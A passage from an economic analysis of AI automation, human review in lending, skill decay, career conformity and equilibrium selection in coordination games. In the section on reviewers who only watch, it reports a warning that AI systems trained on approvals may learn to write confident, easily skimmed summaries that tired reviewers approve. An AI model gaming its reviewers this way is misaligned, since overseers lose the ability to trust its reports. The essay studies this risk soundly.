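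Banerjee and Wang make a similar assumption and defend it by treating the market as a city or region. The AI supplier and many of the owners are based elsewhere and spend their money there. If owners spend some of their profits locally, the feedback in the model changes in strength but does not reverse, as long as workers spend at least as large a share of their income locally as owners do of their profits.

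A harder objection is that if owners save more, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and spend the extra savings, and total demand recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy without frictions, where they agree that no corrective tax would be justified. They answer that the loss is real when rates are already close to zero, or when displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. Their model has no interest rate, so they argue this part of their reply without deriving it from the model.

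Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model automation in an economy with a central bank. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a growing share of their income as they get richer. If the central bank doesn't respond to automation, consumption falls, firms invest less because they expect weak sales, and output drops even though productivity has risen. If it cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, automation causes a boom. Investment rises at first, and workers later consume more than before because output grows enough to outweigh their smaller share of it.

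Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to this remedy. Full employment requires lower real wages at first, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead, so the central bank must tolerate inflation. Later, weak demand from workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and the bank can't cut its rate that far. They do not predict a slump, but their result implies that the layoff trap depends on monetary policy, at least for a whole country. Monetary policy is less help to the city in Banerjee and Wang's model, because a central bank sets one interest rate for everyone and cannot direct the recovered spending to the place that lost the wages.

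Demand can also hold up or fall for reasons unrelated to monetary policy. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, studies an economy where prices adjust freely and households can't fully insure against losing the value of their skills. Automation lowers long-run consumption when it hits low-skilled work hard, makes retraining less likely, wears out existing capital and enriches a few owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Reversing only the retraining assumption, so that AI helps people move up in skill, also raises consumption substantially. A rough comparison with US data places the US near the boundary between the two scenarios. The sign of the demand effect there is therefore uncertain, while both games assume it is negative.

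Job losses so far look too small for either mechanism to show up in aggregate figures. In May 2026 the business magazine Fortune (2026) reported a Stanford finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since late 2022. The venture capital firm a16z countered that the same researchers had found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists people. A fall concentrated in one age group removes far less spending than displacing more than a third of every team in a city would. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a vulnerability, and say the profit losses they predict would require faster and larger displacement than has occurred.

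Lost demand is an even weaker channel for human review, because reviewers are usually a small part of a firm's payroll. Suppose that dropping review displaces about 4% of the team, and that the extra earnings from having people check decisions are a tenth of the central κ. In Banerjee and Wang's formula, β then falls to about 0.04% of payroll, and two stable states exist only if the displaced share is between 3.88% and 3.92%. When a bank stops having people review loan decisions, the lost wages barely affect its rivals' customers. Lost demand could matter for review if firms replaced whole departments, including the reviewers.

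## Loss of human skill and pressure to conform

In the models so far, a lender can bring back its reviewers at the old cost, and they catch as many errors as before. But people who stop making decisions lose some of their ability to make them, so human review may get worse after an industry automates. Managers may also be reluctant to differ from their peers, since they can lose their jobs if an unusual choice goes wrong. Both effects can make automation harder to reverse, but neither necessarily creates a tipping point.

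### Practice, forgetting and sameness

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, study a population of workers who each do a task either unaided or with AI. Their earnings are:

- without AI: bₕ × skill
- with AI: bₐ − cx

Here x is the fraction of workers who use AI, bₐ is the benefit of AI when nobody else uses it, and c is the strength of crowding. Crowding occurs where customers reward originality. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that Frigerio and colleagues cite, access to AI improved the ratings of short stories, especially those by less creative writers, but also made the stories more alike. Each result becomes less distinctive as more people use such tools.

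Skill lies between a minimum η and 1. It rises towards 1 while a person works unaided and falls towards η while the person uses AI. If η is zero and the skill has a half-life of two months, a fully skilled worker who switches to AI has half of the skill left after two months, and a quarter left after four. In the long run, average skill is 1 − (1 − η)x.

As a first approximation, suppose that everyone who works unaided has this average skill. The gain from using AI is then

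D(x) = bₐ − cx − bₕ[1 − (1 − η)x] = bₐ − bₕ + Γx, where Γ = bₕ(1 − η) − c.

This is the same straight line as in the lending example, with Γ in place of β. As AI use spreads, unaided work loses value because skills fade, and AI work loses value because outputs become alike. The choices are strategic complements if unaided work loses more value, and strategic substitutes if AI work does.

With bₕ = 1, η = 0 and c = 0.25, Γ is 0.75. If bₐ is 0.6, a worker loses 0.4 by being the only AI user but gains 0.35 by using AI when everyone else does, and the tipping point is at 53% of workers using AI. If instead c is 1.2 and bₐ is 1.1, Γ is −0.2 and the population settles with half of the workers using AI.

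Workers copy each other rather than calculate any of this. From time to time, each looks at another worker chosen at random, and is more likely to switch to that person's way of working if it pays better. Workers also occasionally switch at random, which keeps a few people in each group. Two stable states are possible only if Γ is more than eight times the rate of this random switching.

Frigerio and colleagues then slowly raise the benefit of AI, bₐ. Most workers stay unaided until bₐ reaches about 0.925, when, by the paper's formulas, AI use jumps from about 5% of workers to nearly all of them. Unaided work returns only if bₐ falls to about 0.325. If bₐ fell only to 0.5, perhaps because the AI's maker raised the price, workers would keep using AI and earn about 0.25 each, although they earned close to 1 before AI spread.

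### Whose skill counts

Skill depends on a person's own practice, however, so those who work unaided are better at it than the population average. Frigerio and colleagues show that the size of this advantage depends on ρ, the rate at which skills change divided by the rate at which people change their way of working. Allowing for it replaces Γ with

bₕ(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c.

Suppose ρ is 1, half of the workers use AI and bₐ is 0.7, so that using AI pays 0.575. Unaided workers have a skill of 0.75 and AI users 0.25, so unaided work pays better and AI use declines. If unaided workers had only the average skill of 0.5, they would earn less than AI users, and AI use would spread.

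| Version of the model | Γ or its replacement | Jump to AI at bₐ of | Jump back at bₐ of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has average skill, c = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| Own skill, ρ = 1, c = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Own skill, ρ = 1, c = 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Simulations with 4,000 workers agreed well with the narrower loop in the second row. Above a ρ of about 2.8, the loop disappears.

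The bottom row shows the effect of more varied AI outputs, which weaken crowding. The jump to AI happens at almost the same point, but AI's benefit must fall much further before the jump back. AI with more varied outputs is therefore harder to give up, at least if nothing else about it changes.

Some lock-in survives at moderate values of ρ because workers who switch between using AI and working unaided bring faded skills into the unaided group. If nobody ever switched, every unaided worker would have full skill however many others used AI, and only crowding would remain. Losing skill does not in itself make one person's best choice depend on what others do. At a bₐ of 0.6, a worker surrounded by AI users earns 0.35. If that worker went back to practising, they would earn less at first but eventually close to 1, so a patient worker would do this whatever the others did.

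The imitation rule has a bias in the other direction, because it may make the return to unaided work look easier than it is. In the example with ρ = 1, an AI user sees unaided workers earning 0.75 and may copy them, but with a skill of 0.25 would earn only 0.25 at first. With a half-life of two months, it would take about seven weeks to catch up with the 0.575 from AI. Someone who foresaw this and couldn't afford the drop in income would stay with AI. Frigerio and colleagues accept that other rules for changing strategy could alter the results.

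Weaker lock-in can also come with greater inequality. When workers stick with their choices for a long time, the population divides into highly skilled people and people with hardly any skill left. Such a population could have an average skill of 0.6, but so could one in which nearly everyone is close to 0.6.

### From workers to firms

The model concerns individuals who imitate one another, not firms. If a lender's reviewers keep practising, they keep their skill, whatever the lender's rivals do. Automation by rivals makes review less valuable to the lender only if the lender and its rivals get that skill from a shared source.

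The labour market could be such a source. If most lenders have automated, the remaining lenders will often hire reviewers from jobs where software made the decisions. Staff turnover would then play the role of changes of mind in the model. Suppose people spend an average of three years at each kind of lender before moving to the other kind, and an unused skill halves in four months. By the same formula, ρ would be about 3, which is too high for a loop when c is 0.25. Faded skills among experienced staff are therefore a weak source of complementarity unless people change jobs often.

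Training may be a stronger one. In the model, skill returns as quickly as it fades, but a beginner could take years to learn to judge business loans. If only a few lenders still train beginners, they bear the whole cost and risk losing the trainees to competitors. Courses and professional bodies may also close for lack of students. In that case each lender that automates does make review more expensive for the rest, and β is positive. The size of the effect depends on how much of a reviewer's skill comes from outside the firm, which the model cannot determine.

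### The safety of doing what others do

Career risk can make people follow their rivals even if nobody loses any skill. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investment managers who rely on AI or on human judgement. The AI systems share some of their errors because they learn from similar data, whereas human managers make independent errors. Meng and Chen give three reasons why AI becomes more attractive as more managers use it:

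- **Self-fulfilling predictions.** When many AI-driven funds act on the same forecast, their trades help to make it come true, so the AI looks more accurate than it is.
- **Liquidity.** More AI traders make it possible to carry out similar strategies with less effect on prices.
- **Career risk.** A manager who departs from the usual strategy and does worse than others may be dismissed.

Managers also have different switching costs, so the equilibrium condition has the same form as the one for lenders with different thresholds. As career pressure grows, the stable state in which managers use a variety of methods merges with the tipping point and disappears (a fold), and the industry jumps to nearly uniform AI use. Meng and Chen stress that this jump happens only if career pressure exceeds a critical level. In their simulation of 500 institutions, AI use rose from 10% to only about 40% over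 20 years, short of the uniform state.

Much of this depends on how the model represents conformity. The pressure to conform comes from a career penalty that grows with the square of the distance between a manager's reliance on AI and the average reliance, and with the chance of doing worse than others. Part of a manager's pay also depends on doing better than the average of other managers, but this gives no reason to copy them, because subtracting that average lowers expected pay by the same amount whatever the manager does.

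Take the simplest case, in which each manager relies on AI completely or not at all and a share a does so. The squared distance from the average is (1 − a)² for an AI user and a² for anyone else. If both are equally likely to do worse than their peers, the gain from using AI is

D(a) = g + K(2a − 1),

where g is AI's own advantage and K is the strength of the career penalty. The table assumes g = 1, so AI is the better method.

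| Career penalty K | Gain if no others use AI | Gain if all others use AI | Tipping point | Stable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | None | All use AI |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | 25% | Both |
| 4 | −3 | +5 | 37.5% | Both |

Conformity can therefore produce two stable states without self-fulfilling predictions, shared errors or loss of skill. It favors whatever most people already do. If AI were the worse method, with g = −1, a penalty of 2 would still keep people using it once everyone had adopted it.

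In this simple version, stronger career pressure also makes it harder for AI to spread from a low level. Meng and Chen describe the opposite, a fold in which growing career pressure destroys the state with less AI. For the penalty to favour AI when only 10% of managers use it, either managers without AI would have to be more than 81 times as likely to do worse than their peers, or employers and clients would have to regard AI as normal already. The second condition may hold for AI tools, since Meng and Chen cite a 2025 survey in which about 91% of hedge funds used them or planned to. But a fund can use AI tools and still have people make its decisions.

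A bank executive's career could end if theirs were the only bank to drop human review and a scandal followed, or if it were the only bank to keep review and it lost half its customers. Where regulators and courts expect a person to check decisions, keeping review is probably safer for the executive's career for now. Automation would become the safer choice once most competitors had dropped review and survived.

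Crowding works against the other two sources of complementarity, much as it does with similar stories. Funds that act on the same forecast compete for the same trades, and a fund that arrives late buys at a price the others have already pushed up. If this loss outweighs the gains from liquidity and self-fulfilling predictions, AI's own advantage g falls as more managers use it, and two stable states are possible only if the pressure to conform is stronger.

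### Does skill loss cause hysteresis?

Meng and Chen also assume that the more a manager relies on AI, the faster the variance of that manager's own errors grows. In their calibration, complete reliance increases the variance by 2% per period, so it doubles in 35 periods, or about seven weeks if each period is a trading day, as in their simulation. Human judgement is therefore a worse alternative after a long spell of AI use, and career pressure must fall below its old critical level before managers return to their own judgement.

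According to one of their theorems, hysteresis is impossible in this kind of market unless some characteristic of the managers, such as skill, changes over time. This conflicts with their account of the fold, because two stable states are enough for hysteresis. The lending industry with varied thresholds showed hysteresis even though its reviewers never lost skill. The theorem would hold if each set of conditions allowed only one equilibrium.

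Skill loss widens the loop by lowering the saving at which the lending industry returns to review. Suppose that after some years of automation, reviewers would miss so many errors that dropping review costs each lender 1 less than it used to. The saving at which the industry returns to review then falls from 0.88 to −0.12. Because this is negative, lenders would not bring reviewers back even if they were free, and someone would have to pay the lenders to do so.

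A regulator who reverses a change in costs soon after the jump therefore faces the original hysteresis loop, but the loop widens if the regulator waits. In the simulation by Meng and Chen, the move towards AI took about eight years, and the move back took more than 15 years after career pressure had ended.

### When quality falls

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who can either verify AI output before using it or accept it unchecked. Accepting it saves effort, but if everyone does so, uncaught errors spread. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper also describes a lock-in where careful users start to delegate once the majority has, because they can't keep up. This is closer to a coordination problem, because in a prisoner's dilemma the careful users would have delegated from the start.

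The formula for the value of delegating, with x for the share who delegate, is

U(x) = P(x)/C + rx,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take and r is the benefit of working in the same way as others. Hila assumes that quality falls once x passes some critical level, because errors accumulate and people lose the ability to notice them. Mass delegation can then reduce everyone's results even though it began as an improvement.

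Whether people would stop delegating at that point depends on what verification pays, which the formula leaves out. Suppose C is 2 and r is 3. Quality is 10 until 40% of people delegate, and then drops by 1 for every further 10 percentage points. If verifying always pays 5.5, the gain from delegating is as follows:

| Share who delegate | Value of delegating | Gain over verifying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | −0.5 |
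| 17% | 5.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 6.2 | +0.7 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | −0.5 |

Once more than 17% of the population delegates, delegation spreads until it reaches 75%. Above that share, errors are common enough that checking is the better choice, so a quarter of the population keeps checking. Frigerio and colleagues find a similar pair of states, one with no AI use and one with partial use, when crowding is mild at first and becomes severe as AI use spreads.

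This brake works only if verification keeps its value. If errors also contaminate the information that verifiers rely on, or if verifiers lose their skill, checking becomes less valuable and delegation can continue to 100%. The brake also fails if customers can't tell which work has been checked, because then they won't pay more for checking. A borrower who gets a fair decision after a wrong refusal elsewhere notices the difference, but an investor buying a bundle of loans may not.

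The crowding of similar stories has no exact counterpart in lending, because lending decisions don't need to be original. But if automated lenders use similar software, they will tend to refuse the same applicants, including some who would repay. A lender whose reviewers can recognise the good borrowers among them has more customers to choose from as its rivals automate. That would reduce β and might leave room for a few lenders with human review.

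### Reviewers who only watch

Frigerio and colleagues let people either practise or use AI, but a reviewer does something in between, checking work done by the software. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this role weakens the abilities it requires. Reviewers work through fewer cases from the beginning, and repeated requests for approval make them less attentive. When something unusual goes wrong, they may no longer understand the situation well enough to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

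Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and produce more material than a person can read. They cite research on experienced programmers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as signs of success and train their systems on them, the systems may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve.

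If this is right, an industry could lose effective review even though no firm decided to drop it and competition played no part. Reviewers would stay on the payroll but approve nearly everything. Lenders that kept their reviewers would also preserve less of the industry's skill than one might expect.

A firm can address this on its own. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that they record their own judgement before seeing the system's. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, such measures raise η, the skill that people keep while using AI. With c at 0.25, the model no longer has two stable states once AI users keep about 73% of the skill of people who work without AI, or about 47% when ρ is 1.

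One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to oversee them.

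### Short experiments, long predictions

Some experimental evidence suggests that using AI weakens unaided performance. Frigerio and colleagues report that, in randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI help with mathematical reasoning and reading improved people's results while they had it but could make them worse at working alone afterwards. The design of the help matters, since in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments on decision-making, people learned more when the AI gave explanations and left the decision to them than when it gave recommendations, although recommendations did improve their immediate decisions.

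As Frigerio and colleagues point out, most of this evidence concerns short-term effects and doesn't establish lasting loss of skill. Their model relies on older research into unused skills, which suggests half-lives of weeks to months. With a half-life of two months, a skill declines by about 1% in a day and 8% in a week. Forgetting at this rate can't explain a noticeable drop in performance within a single session. People may have learned less from the exercise or be less willing to persist with a hard problem, and both effects could pass quickly.

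The evidence on reviewers is also thin. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of automation in several fields, programmers' accounts of losing concentration, and early measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. None of this measures how many bad decisions a loan officer would miss after three years of approving an AI system's recommendations. Meng and Chen's indicator of dependency in finance is based on the wording of investment advisers' regulatory filings, so it shows how firms describe their reliance on AI, not whether their staff could still manage without it.

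Meng and Chen acknowledge that people may have decided to pay less attention because the AI does the work, without losing any skill. This matters for hysteresis because attention can return within days, while a lost skill has to be relearned. An unexpected interruption in access to the AI could show which has happened. Researchers have already used one such interruption, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, to study financial analysis. If people's forecasts recovered almost at once after such an interruption, the hysteresis loop would be no wider than it was without skill loss. A lender could run the same test by switching off its software for a random sample of cases and measuring how long its reviewers took to regain their old accuracy.

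## Which equilibrium an industry reaches

When an industry has two stable states, the payoffs alone do not determine which one it will reach. Economists have proposed four main explanations: the industry's past, firms' expectations of one another, their uncertainty about the payoffs, and their occasional mistakes. These explanations can predict different states for the same industry. For identical lenders with D(a) = s − 5 + 6a, both states are stable while the saving s is between −1 and 5, and the tipping point is (5 − s)/6.

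### Where the industry starts

If firms look only at current profits, the equilibrium an industry reaches depends on where it starts. In Banerjee and Wang's model of local services, each firm can change how it works only at random moments, and the tipping point in their central case is an automated share of 48.1%. If these chances to change come every five years on average, the automated share in a town that starts below the tipping point halves about every three and a half years.

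Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, traces this kind of adjustment to the economist Alfred Marshall and argues that it leaves out future returns. If resources move slowly, moving them must be costly, and anyone who pays that cost should care about future returns as well as today's. Future returns depend on what others will do, which depends on what they expect.

### What firms expect

In Krugman's model, workers choose between two industries, one of which becomes more productive as it grows. From some starting points, the economy can reach either long-run state, depending on what people expect. Krugman calls this range the overlap, and it exists only if people care enough about the future, the economy adjusts quickly enough and each worker's return depends strongly enough on the choices of others. Matsuyama (1991) similarly concluded in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and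 Indeterminacy of Equilibrium* that history alone cannot in general determine whether a country industrialises.

Banerjee and Wang apply this idea to automation. A firm that makes its choice today must keep to it until its next chance to revise, so it cares about the average automated share over that time, with the near future counting more. Suppose firms discount the future at a rate r of 0.05 a year and get chances to revise at a rate ρ of 0.2 a year. If every firm that gets a chance automates, the average share that matters to the firm is

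1 − (1 − a)(r + ρ)/(r + 2ρ) = 1 − 0.56(1 − a).

If every firm keeps or rebuilds its human team, the average is 0.56a. A firm automates if it expects the average to be above 48.1%.

| Automated share at the start | Average if later firms automate | Average if later firms keep or rebuild teams | Paths that can fulfil themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 3% | Human teams |
| 10% | 50% | 6% | Either |
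| 80% | 89% | 44% | Either |
| 90% | 94% | 50% | Automation |

Either path can be self-fulfilling from any starting point between about 7% and 87% automated. The width of this range is ρ/(r + ρ), or 80 percentage points here. If firms revised only every 20 years on average, the range would shrink to between 22% and 72%, so the starting point would determine the outcome in more cases.

These figures assume that switching is free. Switching costs narrow the range because a firm hesitates to make a change it may have to reverse. By Banerjee and Wang's formula, the range disappears in this example once the combined cost of automating and rebuilding the team reaches about 30% of annual payroll, or roughly ten months' pay for each job concerned. Severance, software integration, recruitment and training could plausibly cost that much, so expectations may have less influence than the table suggests.

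Within the range, the theory predicts very little. Krugman found that the economy might move back and forth before settling, just because people expected it to. It could also stay where it was until everyone began to move at some random moment.

### Not knowing what rivals know

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace this indeterminacy to two simplifying assumptions. The first is that everyone knows the payoffs and knows that everyone else knows them. The second is that everyone is certain what the others will do. Suppose instead that each lender's only information about the saving s is its own estimate, which has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5. Economists call this a global game.

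A lender whose estimate is above 5 automates regardless of what it expects its rivals to do. A lender with an estimate of 4.5 would lose 0.5 by automating alone, but it calculates that about 24% of its rivals have estimates above 5 and will automate. Its expected gain is therefore at least 4.5 − 5 + 6 × 0.24, or about 0.9, so it automates too. The same reasoning leads every lender with an estimate above 4.21 to automate. Once lenders realise this about each other, the threshold for automating falls to 3.67, then 3.27, and continues down towards 2.

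The same argument also applies starting from the lowest estimates. Lenders with estimates below −1 keep review whatever their rivals do, so those with estimates below −0.21 keep review too, then those below 0.33, and so on up towards 2. The only rule left is to automate if the estimate is above 2 and keep review if it is below.

A lender whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether it is more or less optimistic than its rivals. It therefore thinks the share of rivals with higher estimates, who will automate, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average it expects half of its rivals to automate, so its expected gain is s − 5 + 3. A lender at the cutoff expects zero gain from automating, so the cutoff is s = 2.

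An action is risk-dominant, a criterion due to Harsanyi and Selten, if it has the higher expected payoff when every share of others taking it is equally likely. In the lending example, automation is risk-dominant when the tipping point is below 50%. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors in their estimates approach zero. Morris and Shin point out that lenders would not need to go through the whole chain of reasoning. They could estimate the saving, treat every automated share as equally likely and choose the action that then pays best.

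All lenders keeping review remains an equilibrium until s reaches 5, but the global game selects automation once s exceeds 2. If each lender earns 10 − 8a with review and 5 + s − 2a without it, then at s = 2.1 they all automate and earn 5.1 each, although they would earn 10 each if they all kept review. Automation makes them better off as a group only when s is above 7. The selection depends only on D, so which state lenders prefer does not affect it.

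*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the result to any number of players and actions. But with more than two actions, the selected outcome may depend on the exact pattern of the errors. This could matter if lenders chose what fraction of their decisions to review.

A more serious objection is that the basic model has everyone choose once, at the same time. A lender with an estimate of 2.1 that sees nearly all its rivals reviewing has no reason to treat every automated share as equally likely. If it responds to what it sees, it keeps review, because it would lose 2.9 by automating alone. The game can instead run over time, but Guimaraes and colleagues (2020) note that such versions are hard to solve and may again have several equilibria.

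### When everyone reads the same forecast

The global game also depends on lenders getting most of their information privately. Suppose a trade association publishes a forecast of s, and each lender combines it with its own estimate. If the lenders' own estimates have a typical error of 0.5, Morris and Shin's formula guarantees a single equilibrium only when the forecast's typical error is at least about 0.95. A forecast roughly half as accurate as a lender's own estimate can therefore bring back several equilibria, because each lender knows that all the others have read it.

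Even a less accurate forecast can have a large effect. If its typical error is 1.2, there is still only one equilibrium. When the forecast is 1, lenders automate only if their combined estimate of the saving is above about 3.4. When the forecast is 3, they automate if that estimate is above about 0.6. Lenders use the forecast to judge both the saving and what their rivals believe. Morris and Shin suggest that financial markets may react strongly to central bank announcements for this reason, even when they contain little news.

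Lenders that buy from the same software vendors and read the same published results, such as Upstart's figure for loans without human involvement, probably have much of their information in common. Morris and Shin's slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007) list several papers in which prices reveal what other people know, and this common signal restores multiple equilibria. The case for a single equilibrium in lending is weak unless lenders learn about the saving mostly from private trials.

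### Savings that keep changing

Frankel and Pauzner (2000), in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, reached a single prediction without assuming private information. In their model, everyone sees the current payoffs, but the payoffs change at random and people can switch only when an opportunity arises. Frankel and Pauzner added these random changes to Matsuyama's model of workers choosing between two industries and showed that they remove the role of self-fulfilling expectations.

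In lending, suppose automation becomes the best choice whatever rivals do once the saving s reaches some high level. A lender choosing when s is just below that level knows that s may well pass it before the lender can choose again, and that its rivals will then automate, so it automates now. This makes automation the best choice at a slightly lower saving too, and the same reasoning then applies at successively lower savings. A matching argument runs upwards from savings so low that review is best whatever rivals do. Together, the two arguments imply that the industry can follow only one path for any given sequence of shocks.

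The past still matters, because lenders cannot all change course at once. *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) provides a formula for the case where shocks are very small, in which a lender acts as though the automated share were (ρ + ra)/(r + 2ρ). At the rates used above, an industry where all lenders review starts to automate when s rises above 2.33, and one where all lenders automate starts to return to review when s falls below 1.67. For completely short-sighted lenders, the two levels would be 5 and −1, so foresight shrinks the hysteresis loop to a ninth of its width. As chances to revise become more frequent, both levels approach 2, and Burdzy and colleagues show that firms then move to the risk-dominant action as quickly as they can revise.

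Banerjee and Wang apply this result to their local economy. Keeping human teams is risk-dominant until AI can displace 37.4% of a team, although it remains an equilibrium for all firms to keep their teams up to 39.2%. In their central case, AI can displace 37.5% of a team, so automation is risk-dominant by a very small margin.

Frankel and Pauzner require that shocks come frequently, last for some time, and be capable of making either choice best whatever others do. Shocks to the cost of AI probably meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to satisfy at the low end. At s = 2, the expected cost of errors and liability, r, would have to rise from 5 to more than 8 for review to be best whatever rivals did. A harsh court ruling might do that, but lenders may consider such a rise impossible.

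If extreme liability is ruled out, the argument for review has no starting point, while the argument for automation still works. In the private-information version, automation would remain the only outcome for savings above 2, and below 2 the industry could be in either state. Ruling out extreme liability would therefore favour automation even if such liability would never have arisen.

The model with shocks also assumes a lot about how firms reason. Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge that people in their model must make complicated calculations, trust others to do the same and agree on fine details of how the economy changes. A lending executive who expects the saving to pass 5 within the next decade is unlikely to reason backward, step by step, to a decision when the saving is 2.4.

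### Rare mistakes

In the fourth answer, firms need no foresight. They respond to the current automated share, but occasionally one makes a mistake or tries something new. At s = 3, the tipping point is an automated share of one third. In an industry of 100 lenders, 34 would have to automate by mistake in the same round to end the state with review, and about 67 would have to restore review by mistake to end the automated state. When mistakes are very rare, the second event is so much less likely than the first that the industry spends almost all its time automated. Game theorists call such a state stochastically stable. Foster and Young introduced this approach in 1990, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, developed it in 1993. In a game like this, it also selects the risk-dominant action.

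However, this can take a very long time. If each lender has a 5% chance of making a mistake in each round, 34 or more of the 100 make one in the same round about once in 10¹⁹ rounds. With 10 lenders, four mistakes are enough, which happens about once in 1,000 rounds. In a sizeable industry, the starting point therefore determines the outcome over any practical period.

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, found that the change can happen much faster if people make mistakes more often when those mistakes reduce their payoff less. With an initial error rate of about 5%, most of a population of any size can adopt a sufficiently better option within about 20 to 50 rounds. The change is this fast only when there is enough random variation to leave a single resting point, so that the process no longer has to escape from a stable state. Kreindler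 and Young note that lasting differences between individuals would have the same effect as mistakes. Their result therefore resembles the fold in the lending industry with varied thresholds, where greater variety could eliminate the state with review. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann, in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*, likewise argue that assuming identical agents makes multiple equilibria seem more common than they are.

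The other exception is competition within small groups. Kreindler and Young describe work by Ellison, and later by Young, in which people respond mainly to a few neighbours. A few mistakes are enough to change a small group's choice, and the group then keeps the new choice even if outsiders have not followed. Since this happens in many groups at once, the time the whole population takes to change does not grow with its size. Lenders could change in this way if they compete in separate towns, but not if they all compete with one another nationally.

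For an industry of identical lenders that starts with 10% automated, the answers compare as follows, with the same discount and revision rates as before and no switching costs:

| Saving s | Tipping point | Short-sighted lenders | Lenders with foresight | Private estimates or rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Review | Review | Review |
| 3 | 33% | Review | Either | Automation |
| 4.8 | 3% | Automation | Automation | Automation |

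The predictions disagree when s is 3, where small public shocks would also lead to automation. Which prediction deserves more trust depends on how lenders decide. If they watch their competitors and revise their policies every few years, the short-sighted column is probably the best guide, and reaching the risk-dominant state could take far too long to matter.

Laboratory evidence is another reason to be cautious about risk dominance. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment with a two-player coordination game in which one equilibrium was both risk-dominant and better for the players. Only half of the subjects chose the action for that equilibrium.

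### Moving first so that others follow

Lenders A and B from the opening table can influence each other, unlike the firms in most of these models, which are too small to do so. Each lender earns 10 when both review and 6 when both automate. A lender that reviews alone earns 3, and one that automates alone earns 9. If the rival is equally likely to do either, automating earns 7.5 on average and reviewing earns 6.5, so automation is risk-dominant.

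Suppose both lenders have automated, and A can reconsider first, followed by B. If A restores review, B earns 10 by following and 9 by staying automated, so B follows. A foresees this and restores review. The lenders escape the worse equilibrium without an agreement, contrary to what both history and risk dominance would predict. Farrell and Saloner made a similar argument in 1985 about firms choosing a technical standard.

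However, B might have lost its best reviewers and prefer to stay automated. A would then earn 3 if it switched to review, so switching is worthwhile only if A thinks the chance that B will follow is above 3/7, or about 43%. Two lenders that would both prefer review could each stay automated because neither is confident enough that the other would follow.

Restoring review first is also harder when other lenders are slow to follow. Suppose 100 lenders at s = 2 are all automated and earn 5 each, and they restore review one at a time, one a month. The first would earn less than 5 for about three years, and would need more than six years to make up the loss. It is therefore much more plausible that a lender would restore review first in a market with a few large lenders than in one with many small ones.

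Announcements are less convincing than moves. Morris and Shin consider players who can share their private information before choosing. Truthful exchange breaks down if each player benefits when the other takes the action, whatever the first plans to do. This is the case here, because a lender that intends to automate earns 9 if its rival reviews and only 6 if it doesn't, and so has an incentive to say that review is worth keeping.

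### When AI makes the strategic choice

So far, people have decided whether a firm keeps human review. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry where each firm lets an AI system choose its whole business model. Each system predicts the results of a large but limited set of options over a limited period, picks the one it predicts will do best, and learns from what happens. It sees results only for the options it has tried. The paper reports no existing system that does all of this, although firms already use AI for parts of the process.

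The industry eventually settles, to within a small error, into what the paper calls a self-confirming equilibrium. Each system predicts the results of its firm's choices almost perfectly and makes the best choice given its beliefs. But its beliefs about untried options can be badly wrong, and nothing it observes will correct them.

This condition is weaker than the one for an ordinary equilibrium, so an industry could get stuck in more ways. Suppose s is 2, r is 5 and the pressure from rivals, β, is zero. Each lender would then earn 3 more by restoring review, whatever the others did. If every lender's system wrongly predicts that restoring review would earn it 1 less, and no test seems worth its cost, all the lenders stay automated. Any one of them could profitably restore review on its own, even though competition appears to be keeping the industry automated.

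People can restart the search by adding a new option to a system's catalogue, but according to the paper, managers may rationally choose not to if current profits are high enough. A profitable lender that has automated has little reason to pay for a trial of human review, even if the trial might show it could do better.

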